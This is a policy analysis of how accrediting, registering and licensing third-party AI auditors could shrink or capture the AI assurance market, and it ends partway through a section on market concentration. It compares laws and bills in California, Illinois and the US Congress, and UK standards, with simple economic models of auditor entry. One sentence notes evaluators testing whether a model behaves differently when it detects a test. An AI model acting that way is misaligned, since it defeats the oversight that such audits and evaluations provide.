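# How accreditation of third-party auditors could shrink or capture the AI assurance market

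## What accreditation of AI auditors means and who does the auditing now

AI assurance means checking whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets stated requirements, and reporting the result. Examples include testing whether a recruitment tool treats men and women alike, reviewing how a bank manages its models, and trying to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. An AI auditor is an outside organisation that checks a system or its developer against a standard or a law, while an evaluator is one that tests what a model can do or how it behaves, whether or not a fixed standard exists. Some organisations do both, and journalists and lawmakers often use the two terms interchangeably.

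Until recently, anyone could sell AI auditing services. Governments have begun to decide who may, and accreditation is one of the main ways they do so. Accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body, the accreditor, that an auditor is competent and independent. It can be voluntary or required by law.

### Who checks whom, and who pays

The UK has a small working example of the chain. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditor, has been piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. UKAS examines an audit firm, which then examines a company's management system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that the company shows to its customers. The certificate is evidence of how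 the company manages AI, but much weaker evidence about any particular model.

Government authorises the accreditor, which assesses the auditor, which audits the company. Payment usually runs in the opposite direction, with the company paying the auditor and the auditor paying the accreditor, so each checker earns its living from the party it checks. Customers, regulators and the public rely on the result but usually pay neither. Many older inspection schemes are funded the same way, and this has caused much of their trouble.

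How independent a third-party auditor can be depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, for instance because a government appointed them. They call a reviewer hired by the company "second-party" and a company assessing itself "first-party", though they concede that the line between second- and third-party blurs in practice. By this definition, much of what the industry sells as third-party assurance is second-party. DSIT defines the term more loosely, to include any outside firm.

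### What each kind of approval forbids

Accreditation is one of several ways of sorting auditors, and the names for these vary by country and profession. They are easiest to tell apart by what each one bars unapproved people from doing.

| Instrument | What the approving body looks at | What those without it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Basic information and a fee; little or no test of competence | Offer the service, if registration is compulsory |
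| Certification of individuals | A person's knowledge, usually through training and an examination | Use the title; they may still audit |
| Accreditation of firms | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Call themselves accredited, or serve clients whom a law or contract obliges to use an accredited firm |
| Designation | A firm's fitness for a task that a particular law defines | Issue a report that satisfies that law; they may audit for other purposes |
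| Licensing | Fitness to do the work at all | Do the work |

The EU's notified bodies, which certify products under EU law, hold designations. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) in recent US laws and bills will have roughly the same status, though the details vary by state. In the UK, "professional registration" can mean a rigorous test of a person's skills against a professional standard, as it does for dentists, which is far closer to licensing than to adding a name to a list. DSIT also considers a quality mark that would be awarded for a single process, such as a bias audit, without examining the rest of the firm's work.

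A voluntary scheme can also become mandatory in practice without any change in the law. *One year on* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors now require assurance evidence in due diligence, that insurers factor it into coverage decisions and that procurement teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts. If those buyers start to insist on accredited auditors, unaccredited auditors would lose their customers even though they could still legally work.

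### Ordinary assurance: many buyers, hundreds of small sellers

The best official count of the AI assurance market comes from the UK. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services there, with 12,572 employees. The usual headline figure of £1.01 billion is the firms' gross value added, which is the value of what they produce minus the cost of what they buy in, so their combined revenue must be higher. techUK was still quoting the 2024 estimates in September 2026.

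Many of these 524 firms are not auditors in the strict sense. The largest group, 225, are AI developers that also sell assurance. Another 182 are diversified firms with other lines of business, 33 are companies that use AI and built assurance in-house, and only 84 specialise in it. A developer can check another company's system, but it is not a third party when it checks its own. The specialists and developers together employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves the other 215 firms with about 500 people, or a little over two each. DSIT's 2025 roadmap repeats the 524 figure but also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", presumably using a narrower definition. Anyone who later claims that accreditation shrank the British market will have to establish which figure to use as the baseline.

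The specialists are new, and most are very small businesses. A government study in 2023 found only 17 of them. Their customers are mainly in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), from the DRCF, a joint forum of UK regulators, drew on interviews with providers and found that larger firms tend to offer a full technical audit, while smaller ones often offer a lighter review of governance. The interviews also showed that large providers may lack expertise in narrow fields such as facial recognition, so a rule that favoured large firms would not favour competence in every field.

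### Frontier evaluation: a handful of buyers, few capable sellers

The buyers of tests for the most capable general-purpose models are the frontier developers, the few companies that train those models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Most evaluators had the same access as the public. A few got early or privileged access, typically under one-off confidential contracts, and the developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

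Access to models matters to frontier AI evaluators at least as much as money. An evaluator that offends a developer may lose access to one of the few models worth evaluating, whereas in ordinary assurance it would lose a fee and could look for another client among hundreds of companies. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators as dependent on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

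Safety claims for AI systems rest largely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and says they rest entirely on such evaluations. That is too strong, because government institutes in the UK and the US have also tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Still, even the most thorough private work depends on the developer. One of the first reviews that Brundage and colleagues accept as an audit, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, was an examination of a risk report by the developer Anthropic, and the nonprofit evaluator METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to carry it out.

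Demand is rising quickly. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that in September 2026 California enacted one law on standards for IVOs and another creating a registry of evaluators, and that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month supporting standards for independent evaluators.

### The case for accreditation

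The economic argument starts from the difficulty of judging an audit from outside. Suppose a careful audit costs £100,000 to carry out and a superficial one £30,000. Customers would pay £120,000 for a careful audit and £40,000 for a superficial one if they could tell them apart, but they can't. If half the auditors are careful, a sensible customer offers at most the average, £80,000. Careful auditors lose money at that price, so they leave or do less thorough work. Customers learn to expect less, and the price falls towards £40,000. Eventually nobody can buy a careful audit, including customers who would have paid for one.

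Economists call this adverse selection. An accreditor interrupts it by judging auditors' work for customers who cannot, provided the accreditor can tell good work from bad.

Practitioners make the same case. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary, argues that a credible market keeps auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discusses the White House accord of 29 September 2026, under which large AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring it, but the point about the accord still holds.

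Accreditation also has support from people with less commercial interest in it. Frontier Economics produced the British estimates, and its summary *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists information asymmetry (sellers knowing more than buyers) as one of four barriers to market growth and accreditation schemes as one of five areas for policy. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands and quality marks when deciding what to trust. The groups had only 35 participants, but the finding is unsurprising.

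There is much less evidence that careless auditors are displacing careful ones. DSIT says that the quality of services on the market is unclear, not that it is low. Its most concrete figure comes from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. That is worrying, but the figure covers tools rather than auditors, and it does not measure prices or which auditors leave the market. For now, the argument that careless auditors undercut careful ones rests on theory and on testimony from interested parties.

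The example with invented prices assumed that the customer wanted a good audit. A company that buys a report on itself may prefer a lenient one. The providers whom DRCF interviewed named reputation as the main reason their clients come to them, and a client seeking reputation has little reason to pay extra for an auditor who is more likely to find faults. Checking an auditor's competence before accrediting it does not change that, because the accredited firm still needs the client's next contract. This is probably why Brundage and colleagues want not only an accreditation programme but also an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate frontier models, so they too have a stake in the design.

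Accreditors can also compete on leniency. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) note that two professional associations had already launched credentials that include AI audit training, and they expect more to follow. When several bodies sell credentials for profit, the quickest and cheapest has an advantage, and the lemon problem affects credentials as well as audits. They propose that policymakers set a minimum standard for training and credentialing.

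### The case that it is too early

The most serious objection to accrediting AI auditors now is that much of AI assurance has no agreed measure to judge them against. DSIT took this view in its roadmap. It judged accreditation promising but the market "not yet mature enough", because services vary so much that general requirements for firms would be hard to write, and because the standards that could underpin accredited work are few and narrow. It also warned that certifying individual audit processes can imply that experts agree on a method when they do not, and may make it harder for firms to change the method as knowledge improves.

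According to Faveri and colleagues, nobody has settled whether an AI audit should examine the training data, the model, the testing procedures or the organisation's management. It is also unclear whether the threshold for passing should be 50%, 80% or something else. The 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed on how to apply those competencies and on who should accredit auditors, and some complained that standards already narrow what an assurance exercise can cover. Groves and colleagues conclude that accrediting or certifying professionals is no "silver bullet".

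The objection is strongest for frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001 is usable today because it concerns management systems, which auditors have long known how to inspect. Methods are still changing for testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon or behaves differently when it detects a test. An accreditor could easily end up approving firms for their skill at inspecting management systems, which is the least important part of the job.

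DSIT chose to start with people rather than firms, through a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to professional certification. It thought it was too early to create a regulated profession. A year later, techUK reported that a consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was still working on both documents, and that no professional body existed to uphold standards. The delay could show that the field was not ready, or it could show the harm of waiting. The providers DRCF interviewed wanted standards and accreditation together, and some experts advised building on existing accreditation institutions rather than creating new ones for AI.

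American lawmakers are already acting on third-party AI audits while the debate continues. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* identifies three states that have laid the groundwork for audits of frontier models.

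Critics fear three outcomes from such rules. First, fees, paperwork and waiting times could reduce the number of auditors and leave the work to large established firms. DSIT notes that certification under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for the security of IT products, took an average of six months to a year, and that many firms opted out because of the cost. Second, audited companies, incumbent auditors or a government could capture the scheme, steering it towards their own interests so that it would, as Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) puts it, "do more to protect AI companies than people". Third, the work could move abroad, to places where approval is easier or unnecessary. The market for ordinary assurance could lose dozens of small firms and still function, but in frontier evaluation the loss of two or three capable organisations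 might leave a developer with hardly any independent evaluators to choose from.

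## The licensing and accreditation rules being written for AI auditors

How many auditors a rule drives out depends first on how hard approval is to get, and most rules enacted so far make it easy. California's new register requires a form and a fee. At the other extreme, a bill in the US Congress would license an auditor only after a federal official had judged every element of the auditor's plan adequate, and would revoke the licence if a model the auditor had verified proved too dangerous. The table compares the main schemes as of early December 2026.

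| Scheme | Who needs approval | Who approves | What the auditor must show | Date | How an auditor loses approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (law) | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit | Government Operations Agency | Business details, a description of its methods, and an annual fee | 1 January 2029 | Removal for a violation, after notice and a chance to cure or contest it |
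| California SB 813 (law) | Only auditors that want the title of IVO | The same agency | Expertise, qualified staff and independence, under criteria still to come | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Nobody | Nobody | Competence, with no official check beforehand | Annual audits from 2028 | No approval to lose |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (federal bill) | Nobody | Nobody | Demonstrated competence and no financial tie to the client | One year after enactment | No approval to lose |
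| FRONTIER Act, IVO licence (federal bill) | Any IVO that assesses a very large developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Licensing rules due 180 days after enactment | Compulsory revocation on any of six findings |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 (voluntary) | Certifiers that want accredited status | A national accreditor, such as UKAS | Competence, impartiality and consistent procedures | UK pilot under way | Suspension or withdrawal by the accreditor |

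### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, as part of a wave of tech bills described in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Only the registration law, AB 1405, restricts who may work as an auditor. Under the enacted text, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency, which houses the state's technology office (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

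To register, an auditor gives its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it already holds, a description of itself of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name any standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable, though the auditor may black out trade secrets. The agency sets the annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

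The act gives the agency no power to refuse a complete filing because the applicant looks incompetent. It requires no examination or minimum number of staff, and an auditor that follows no recognised standard can name none.

The tougher requirements apply once an auditor has registered and starts work. It must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and its team must collectively have the skills the audit needs. It may not audit its own work, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The auditor must disclose in its report anything it could not examine, and keep the supporting documents for ten years. The act treats licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules as meeting the report and independence requirements. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company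 for a year after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

An incompetent firm can therefore register, but it breaks the law if it conducts an audit. Detection depends largely on complaints, because the act provides for investigations only after someone reports a violation. The act protects auditors' employees who report violations. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. This protects small firms from losing their livelihood over a paperwork error, but it also gives careless firms a second chance.

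California's registration of auditors is a weak remedy for customers' inability to tell a careful audit from a superficial one. The published procedures will help only buyers who know how to read them. Auditors must display their state registration number on all their advertising, but the disclaimer that California does not endorse them appears on the agency's website. Some customers will probably take the number for a mark of quality.

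The agency could also raise the barrier without another vote in the legislature. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to meet any further professional standards on independence, competence or conduct that the agency adopts. If the agency used that power to require a particular certificate or a minimum amount of experience, for example, the register would start to work like a licence. The register's effect on the market after 2029 will depend on the agency's regulations as well as the act.

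### What a "covered AI audit" leaves out

The ban applies only to covered audits, so how much of the market it affects depends on their definition. A covered AI audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". The ban therefore does not apply to audits of something other than a company's controls, or of controls that are not needed to comply with California law.

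SB 1119, which Newsom signed the same month, requires companion chatbot operators to undergo outside child-safety audits, as Lau and colleagues report. Those audits very probably fit the definition.

An audit can also count as a "covered audit" under AB 1405 when no law requires it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer voluntarily hires an outside firm to check its compliance, the firm is assessing controls that state law requires, and from 2029 it would apparently need to register. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would not have required the firm to register, because it defined a "covered audit" as one conducted under a state statute that requires an audit, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee.

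Much AI assurance falls outside the registration requirement. A company can use an unregistered certifier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to reassure its customers, and an investor can get a due-diligence report from an unregistered auditor. Audits against EU or federal rules don't require registration either, unless the auditor also checks controls that California law requires. In-house compliance teams are probably exempt too, since the act defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". On the most natural reading, the requirement also excludes tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because they examine the model rather than the developer's controls.

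Frontier evaluators will find this line hard to draw. A review of a developer's risk report, of the kind METR carried out for Anthropic, may cover both what a model can do and whether the safeguards around it work. If state law requires those safeguards, only the part of the review about them looks like a covered audit. Bias tests raise a similar problem, because they measure what a recruitment tool does, but an employer may run them as one of its controls for complying with California's rules on discrimination. Because the registration form is short and the fee is tied to costs, most firms in doubt will probably register. The vagueness would matter much more to them if the agency later attached demanding standards to registration.

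Another provision could exclude some audits that AB 1405 would otherwise cover. AB 1405 is not to "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit that another law requires, if that law becomes operative before AB 1405's own effective dates. This may mean only that the register can't hold up audits that are already due. It could also be read to exempt the people who conduct those audits from registering at all, in which case audit duties that start before 2029 might stay outside the scheme permanently.

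### California's IVO designation

SB 813 creates a more selective, voluntary status for auditors, the IVO. An IVO is an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The act sets no date for designating the first IVO.

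Applicants will have to submit evidence of their qualifications, along with the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use, and enough documentation for the agency to verify their claims. In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has enough technical expertise on staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the party it assesses. An IVO may charge that party a reasonable market rate, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

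The criteria are to address these topics, but the agency decides how much to demand on each. "Sufficient technical expertise" might mean two experienced researchers or a department of fifty. Under the act, the agency should draw on existing professional and audit standards where practicable and avoid making auditors repeat work they have done under similar requirements. That should keep costs down for firms that already hold an accreditation. It helps a new frontier evaluator much less, because existing audit standards contain little guidance on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

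The agency must also write procedures for removing an IVO that take into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Designated IVOs will report every year on their methods and on any change in funding that bears on their independence.

Designation may have little commercial value, because the act does not require anyone to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. This gives companies a reason to have audits that follow such a standard, but they could apparently get the same benefit by hiring a firm without IVO status. Demand for IVOs will depend mostly on whether insurers or large customers ask for them, or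 later laws require them. If not, a strict test for designation would do the market little harm, because auditors who failed it could continue nearly the same work. From 2029, an IVO that performs covered audits will also need to be on the AB 1405 register.

### Competence without a licence

Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for auditors by requiring annual audits from 2028, but it does not license the auditors. It requires them to be competent, though no government body certifies their competence before they start work.

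The federal FRONTIER Act would use a similar design for its lower tier. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original co-sponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Franklin described the bill's targets as "the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work.

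The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, sorts frontier developers by size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is "large" if, over the previous 36 months and together with its affiliates, it both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it both had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

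Large developers would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with their own published safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

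Taken literally, that last requirement favours firms over individuals and established firms over new ones. A safety researcher who has just left a frontier developer to work alone may know more about the subject than any accounting firm, but has no experience of employing other experts. The developer may also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which a large firm can handle more easily than a small one.

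If the law requires auditors to be competent but doesn't license them, the developer must judge who qualifies. Under the federal bill, a developer that breached the audit rules could pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A cautious developer has good reason to pick a famous firm, because there is no official list to consult and the government might later find its auditor incompetent. A licence could help an unknown firm by giving clients evidence of its competence. A market without licences is therefore not necessarily open to new firms, though there is no evidence yet of how strong this effect would be, because neither the Illinois nor the federal audit requirements are in force.

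### The federal IVO licence

In addition to the annual audit, very large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether their framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. This duty would start only once the government has licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on work. The annual auditor checks whether a company did what it promised. The IVO must also judge whether the promises are good enough, which is harder, and the requirements for becoming an IVO are much stricter.

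An applicant submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the bill creates. The plan sets out the applicant's benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, how it will keep up with changes in the technology, which subcontractors it will use, and what technical qualifications its people have. Panels of experts on particular risks may advise. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary has to make at least two findings:

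- The applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry.
- Every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The federal bill's independence finding covers ties to the whole AI industry, while SB 813 covers only ties to the party being assessed. The federal bill also directs the Under Secretary to write rules on where IVOs get their money. Some income from AI companies is presumably acceptable, since the developer retains the IVO and a total ban would leave no one eligible. But many of the people able to evaluate frontier models have worked for a developer, and many evaluators rely on developers for contracts or access. A strict regulator could therefore use the finding to disqualify most of the existing field, while a lenient one could require only a disclosure form.

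The finding on the plan is stranger, because no auditor's plan can literally "ensure" acceptable mitigation. An IVO can detect weak safeguards and recommend better ones, but only the developer can make a model safer. Acceptable mitigation is also hard to measure. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An IVO would therefore have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits that nobody has yet quantified. DSIT saw no agreed measure to judge auditors against, but the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations within 180 days.

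### How an IVO would lose its licence

Several of the six grounds for revocation are conventional. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its plan is materially misleading, that it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, that a change has compromised its independence from the industry, or that it has failed to meet its obligations under the act. An IVO also loses its licence if technology has made its methods obsolete, which is a fair ground but a real risk because methods in the field change yearly.

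The remaining ground for revocation has no obvious equivalent in the other schemes. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation. The IVO can avoid revocation only by showing that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended corrections that would have been adequate, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them, not from any deficiency in its own work.

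Suppose an IVO reviews a developer's protections against misuse for weapons and finds them adequate. Eight months later, someone discovers a way around them that no expert had foreseen, and the Under Secretary finds that the model's mitigation was not acceptable. The IVO loses its licence because it did not identify the weakness, however careful its work was. Under an exception, it would keep the licence if it had warned of the weakness and proposed an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But if the developer had adopted the fix and the fix had failed, the exception would not apply, because the recommendation was inadequate and the developer did implement it. An IVO can sometimes protect its licence by warning of a weakness after its original review, since it must issue a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding no longer holds, and warnings in those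 reports count towards the exception.

Such a rule makes sense because checks on competence don't address a client's preference for a lenient auditor. An IVO that risks its whole business each time it passes a weak safeguard has a strong motive to look harder. The bill also makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity matters for small firms, which could not survive a billion-dollar claim and would struggle to insure against one.

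Even so, the rule punishes IVOs for bad luck as well as bad work. It also gives them a reason to list every conceivable weakness and recommend a correction for each, so that any later failure is already on file. A report with 300 warnings is less useful to a regulator than one with five. A large accounting firm that lost its IVO licence would still have its other business, while a specialist evaluator might have to close. The firms that best understood how unreliable current tests are would have the most reason not to become IVOs. The bill as introduced has no exception for IVOs that used the best methods available at the time. Such an exception would remove much of this deterrent while keeping most of the incentive to be careful.

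Its drafters evidently expected few IVOs to enter the market. They called for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others from entering.

### Where the federal bill stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of two committees that received it. Trahan has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte, who co-led the original, is not formally on the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him. The revision keeps the IVOs, but its detailed rules may differ from the July text.

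The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over third-party audits of catastrophic risk, which would have put the Illinois audits in doubt. AB 1405 might have survived, since its obligations fall mainly on auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, so an auditor could need both a federal licence and a Californian registration for the same client.

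Two rival proposals appeared in the same week of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on IVOs. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to do the testing. If Congress chose the second approach, who may audit frontier models would matter much less, because the government would do much of the work itself.

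Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democratic proposals, at least, look more likely to pass than they did in the summer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. President Trump can still veto any bill they pass.

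The first large wave of demand for frontier auditors will arrive before any of these tests exists. The signatories of the White House accord include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is two years before California starts to require registration. By the time officials ask for experience, the firms that win this work will have an advantage over later entrants.

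### Britain, ISO/IEC 42006 and Virginia

Britain does not yet require new AI auditors to be licensed or accredited. DSIT's roadmap considered three ways to assure the quality of their work: certifying individual auditors, certifying a particular audit process, and accrediting the whole firm. Certifying individuals would let a two-person company qualify on its founders' skills. Certifying a process would suit a firm that does one thing well, such as testing facial recognition. Accrediting a firm involves examining its management, records and safeguards for impartiality, and much of that costs nearly as much for five employees as for five hundred. DSIT chose to start with individuals, the option least likely to push small firms out.

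Firms can seek accreditation through an international standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A national accreditor such as UKAS typically reviews the certifier's procedures, checks that its auditors are competent, watches some of them conduct an audit, and reassesses the certifier periodically. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the certifier stops meeting the requirements.

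A certifier already accredited for information security has most of the systems and procedures that accreditation requires and can extend them to AI. A startup that tests models would have to build them from scratch, though for now the law doesn't require it to. Certifiers can still issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, but the EU's AI Act reserves some assessments for notified bodies.

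Virginia is studying the subject before it legislates. Its report was due in November 2026.

### Ranking the schemes by barrier to entry

So far, the difficulty of getting an approval has not matched the legal consequences of going without it. California's register is the easiest approval to obtain, yet it carries the table's only enacted ban on operating without approval. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 takes far more work and remains optional. The approvals rank roughly as follows, from the lowest barrier to the highest.

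1. **The White House accord and Britain's planned code of ethics.** Developers choose their own auditors under the accord, and nobody has to sign the code.
2. **California AB 1405.** An auditor needs a form, a fee and a written procedure. The agency could raise this barrier considerably through later standards.
3. **Illinois SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit.** No one has to apply for anything, but a firm without real expertise does not qualify, and the federal wording also asks for a track record.
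4. **California SB 813.** This place is provisional, because the agency has yet to write the criteria. If it borrows heavily from existing accreditation standards, designation could become as demanding as ISO/IEC 42006.
5. **Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006.** An outside body inspects the firm and keeps coming back. Established certifiers have a long head start.
6. **The FRONTIER Act's IVO licence.** An applicant must satisfy a federal official that it is independent of the whole industry and that every element of its plan is adequate, in a field without settled methods. It can then lose the licence over a danger that nobody foresaw, and without the licence it could not do the work for which the bill creates the demand.

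## How entry costs and fees reduce the number of auditors

Much of the cost of approval is fixed, so it takes a bigger share of a small auditor's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose approval costs $100,000 a year and an audit sells for $60,000. An auditor that performs five audits a year spends a third of its revenue on approval, while one that performs 500 spends about 0.3%.

The small firm can't simply pass the cost on, because its larger rival has almost no added cost and can keep its price the same. The small firm can specialise in work that large firms do badly, merge with another small firm, or leave the market. Overlapping schemes add to the cost. The California Board of Accountancy warned that an earlier version of AB 1405 could do this by putting the same auditors under two regulators, according to CalMatters's record of the bill.

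### How many auditors a market can support

A textbook model gives a sense of how far a fixed cost can cut the number of firms. Take n identical auditors that compete by deciding how many audits to offer, which economists call Cournot competition. Each audit costs c to perform, and the price falls in a straight line as the total number of audits, Q, rises, so the price is a − bQ. Each firm chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell. It then sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) audits at a price that exceeds their cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives its yearly profit before fixed costs:

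profit = S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

S measures the size of the market. Four times as many clients of the same kind would make S four times as large.

Now suppose that each firm must also pay a fixed cost F every year, approval included. New firms enter as long as they can cover F, so the number settles where profit equals F:

(n + 1)² = S/F

If S is 100 and F is 1, the market supports nine firms. If approval raises F to 4, that number falls to four. The total number of audits falls by only about 11%, because each remaining firm does more work. But the margin on each audit doubles, and a client unhappy with its auditor has three alternatives instead of eight.

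In a smaller market, with S at 16, the same rise in F reduces the number of firms from three to one. Frontier evaluation has only a handful of buyers, so it is closer to this case than to the first.

The model makes some strong assumptions. Its firms are identical, so it can't show which ones would leave. They pay F every year. If approval instead cost a lot at the start and little afterwards, it would keep out new firms without driving out existing ones. The model also assumes that approval doesn't affect demand, but in practice buyers might purchase more audits if they trusted approved auditors more.

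### Mandates bring in clients

A law that requires companies to buy audits can offset the cost of approval. If F is 4 and a mandate raises S from 100 to 400, the market supports nine firms again. The number of firms depends only on the ratio of S to F, so a mandate that doubled demand would support only six. The model probably understates the effect on prices, because a company that must have an audit can't decline to buy one when auditors charge more.

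There is some evidence that mandates create auditors. A California Assembly analysis in CalMatters's record of AB 1405 attributes the existence of many AI audit firms, including Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, largely to New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of automated hiring tools. But the analysis doesn't compare the number of firms before and after the law, and some might have grown without it.

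When a California Senate committee considered AB 1405, a bill setting rules for AI auditors, in July 2025, no California law yet required the kind of audit the bill then covered, according to the committee's analysis. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, expected people to enter the field once a market existed. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed it, argued that the field lacked the standards and resources for compulsory audits. The child-safety audits that SB 1119 now requires will create some demand, but nobody yet knows whether auditors will earn enough from it to pay for registration.

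### Measuring concentration

The number of firms is a poor guide to how they divide the market, so economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), four equal-sized firms score 2,500, and nine score about 1,111. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

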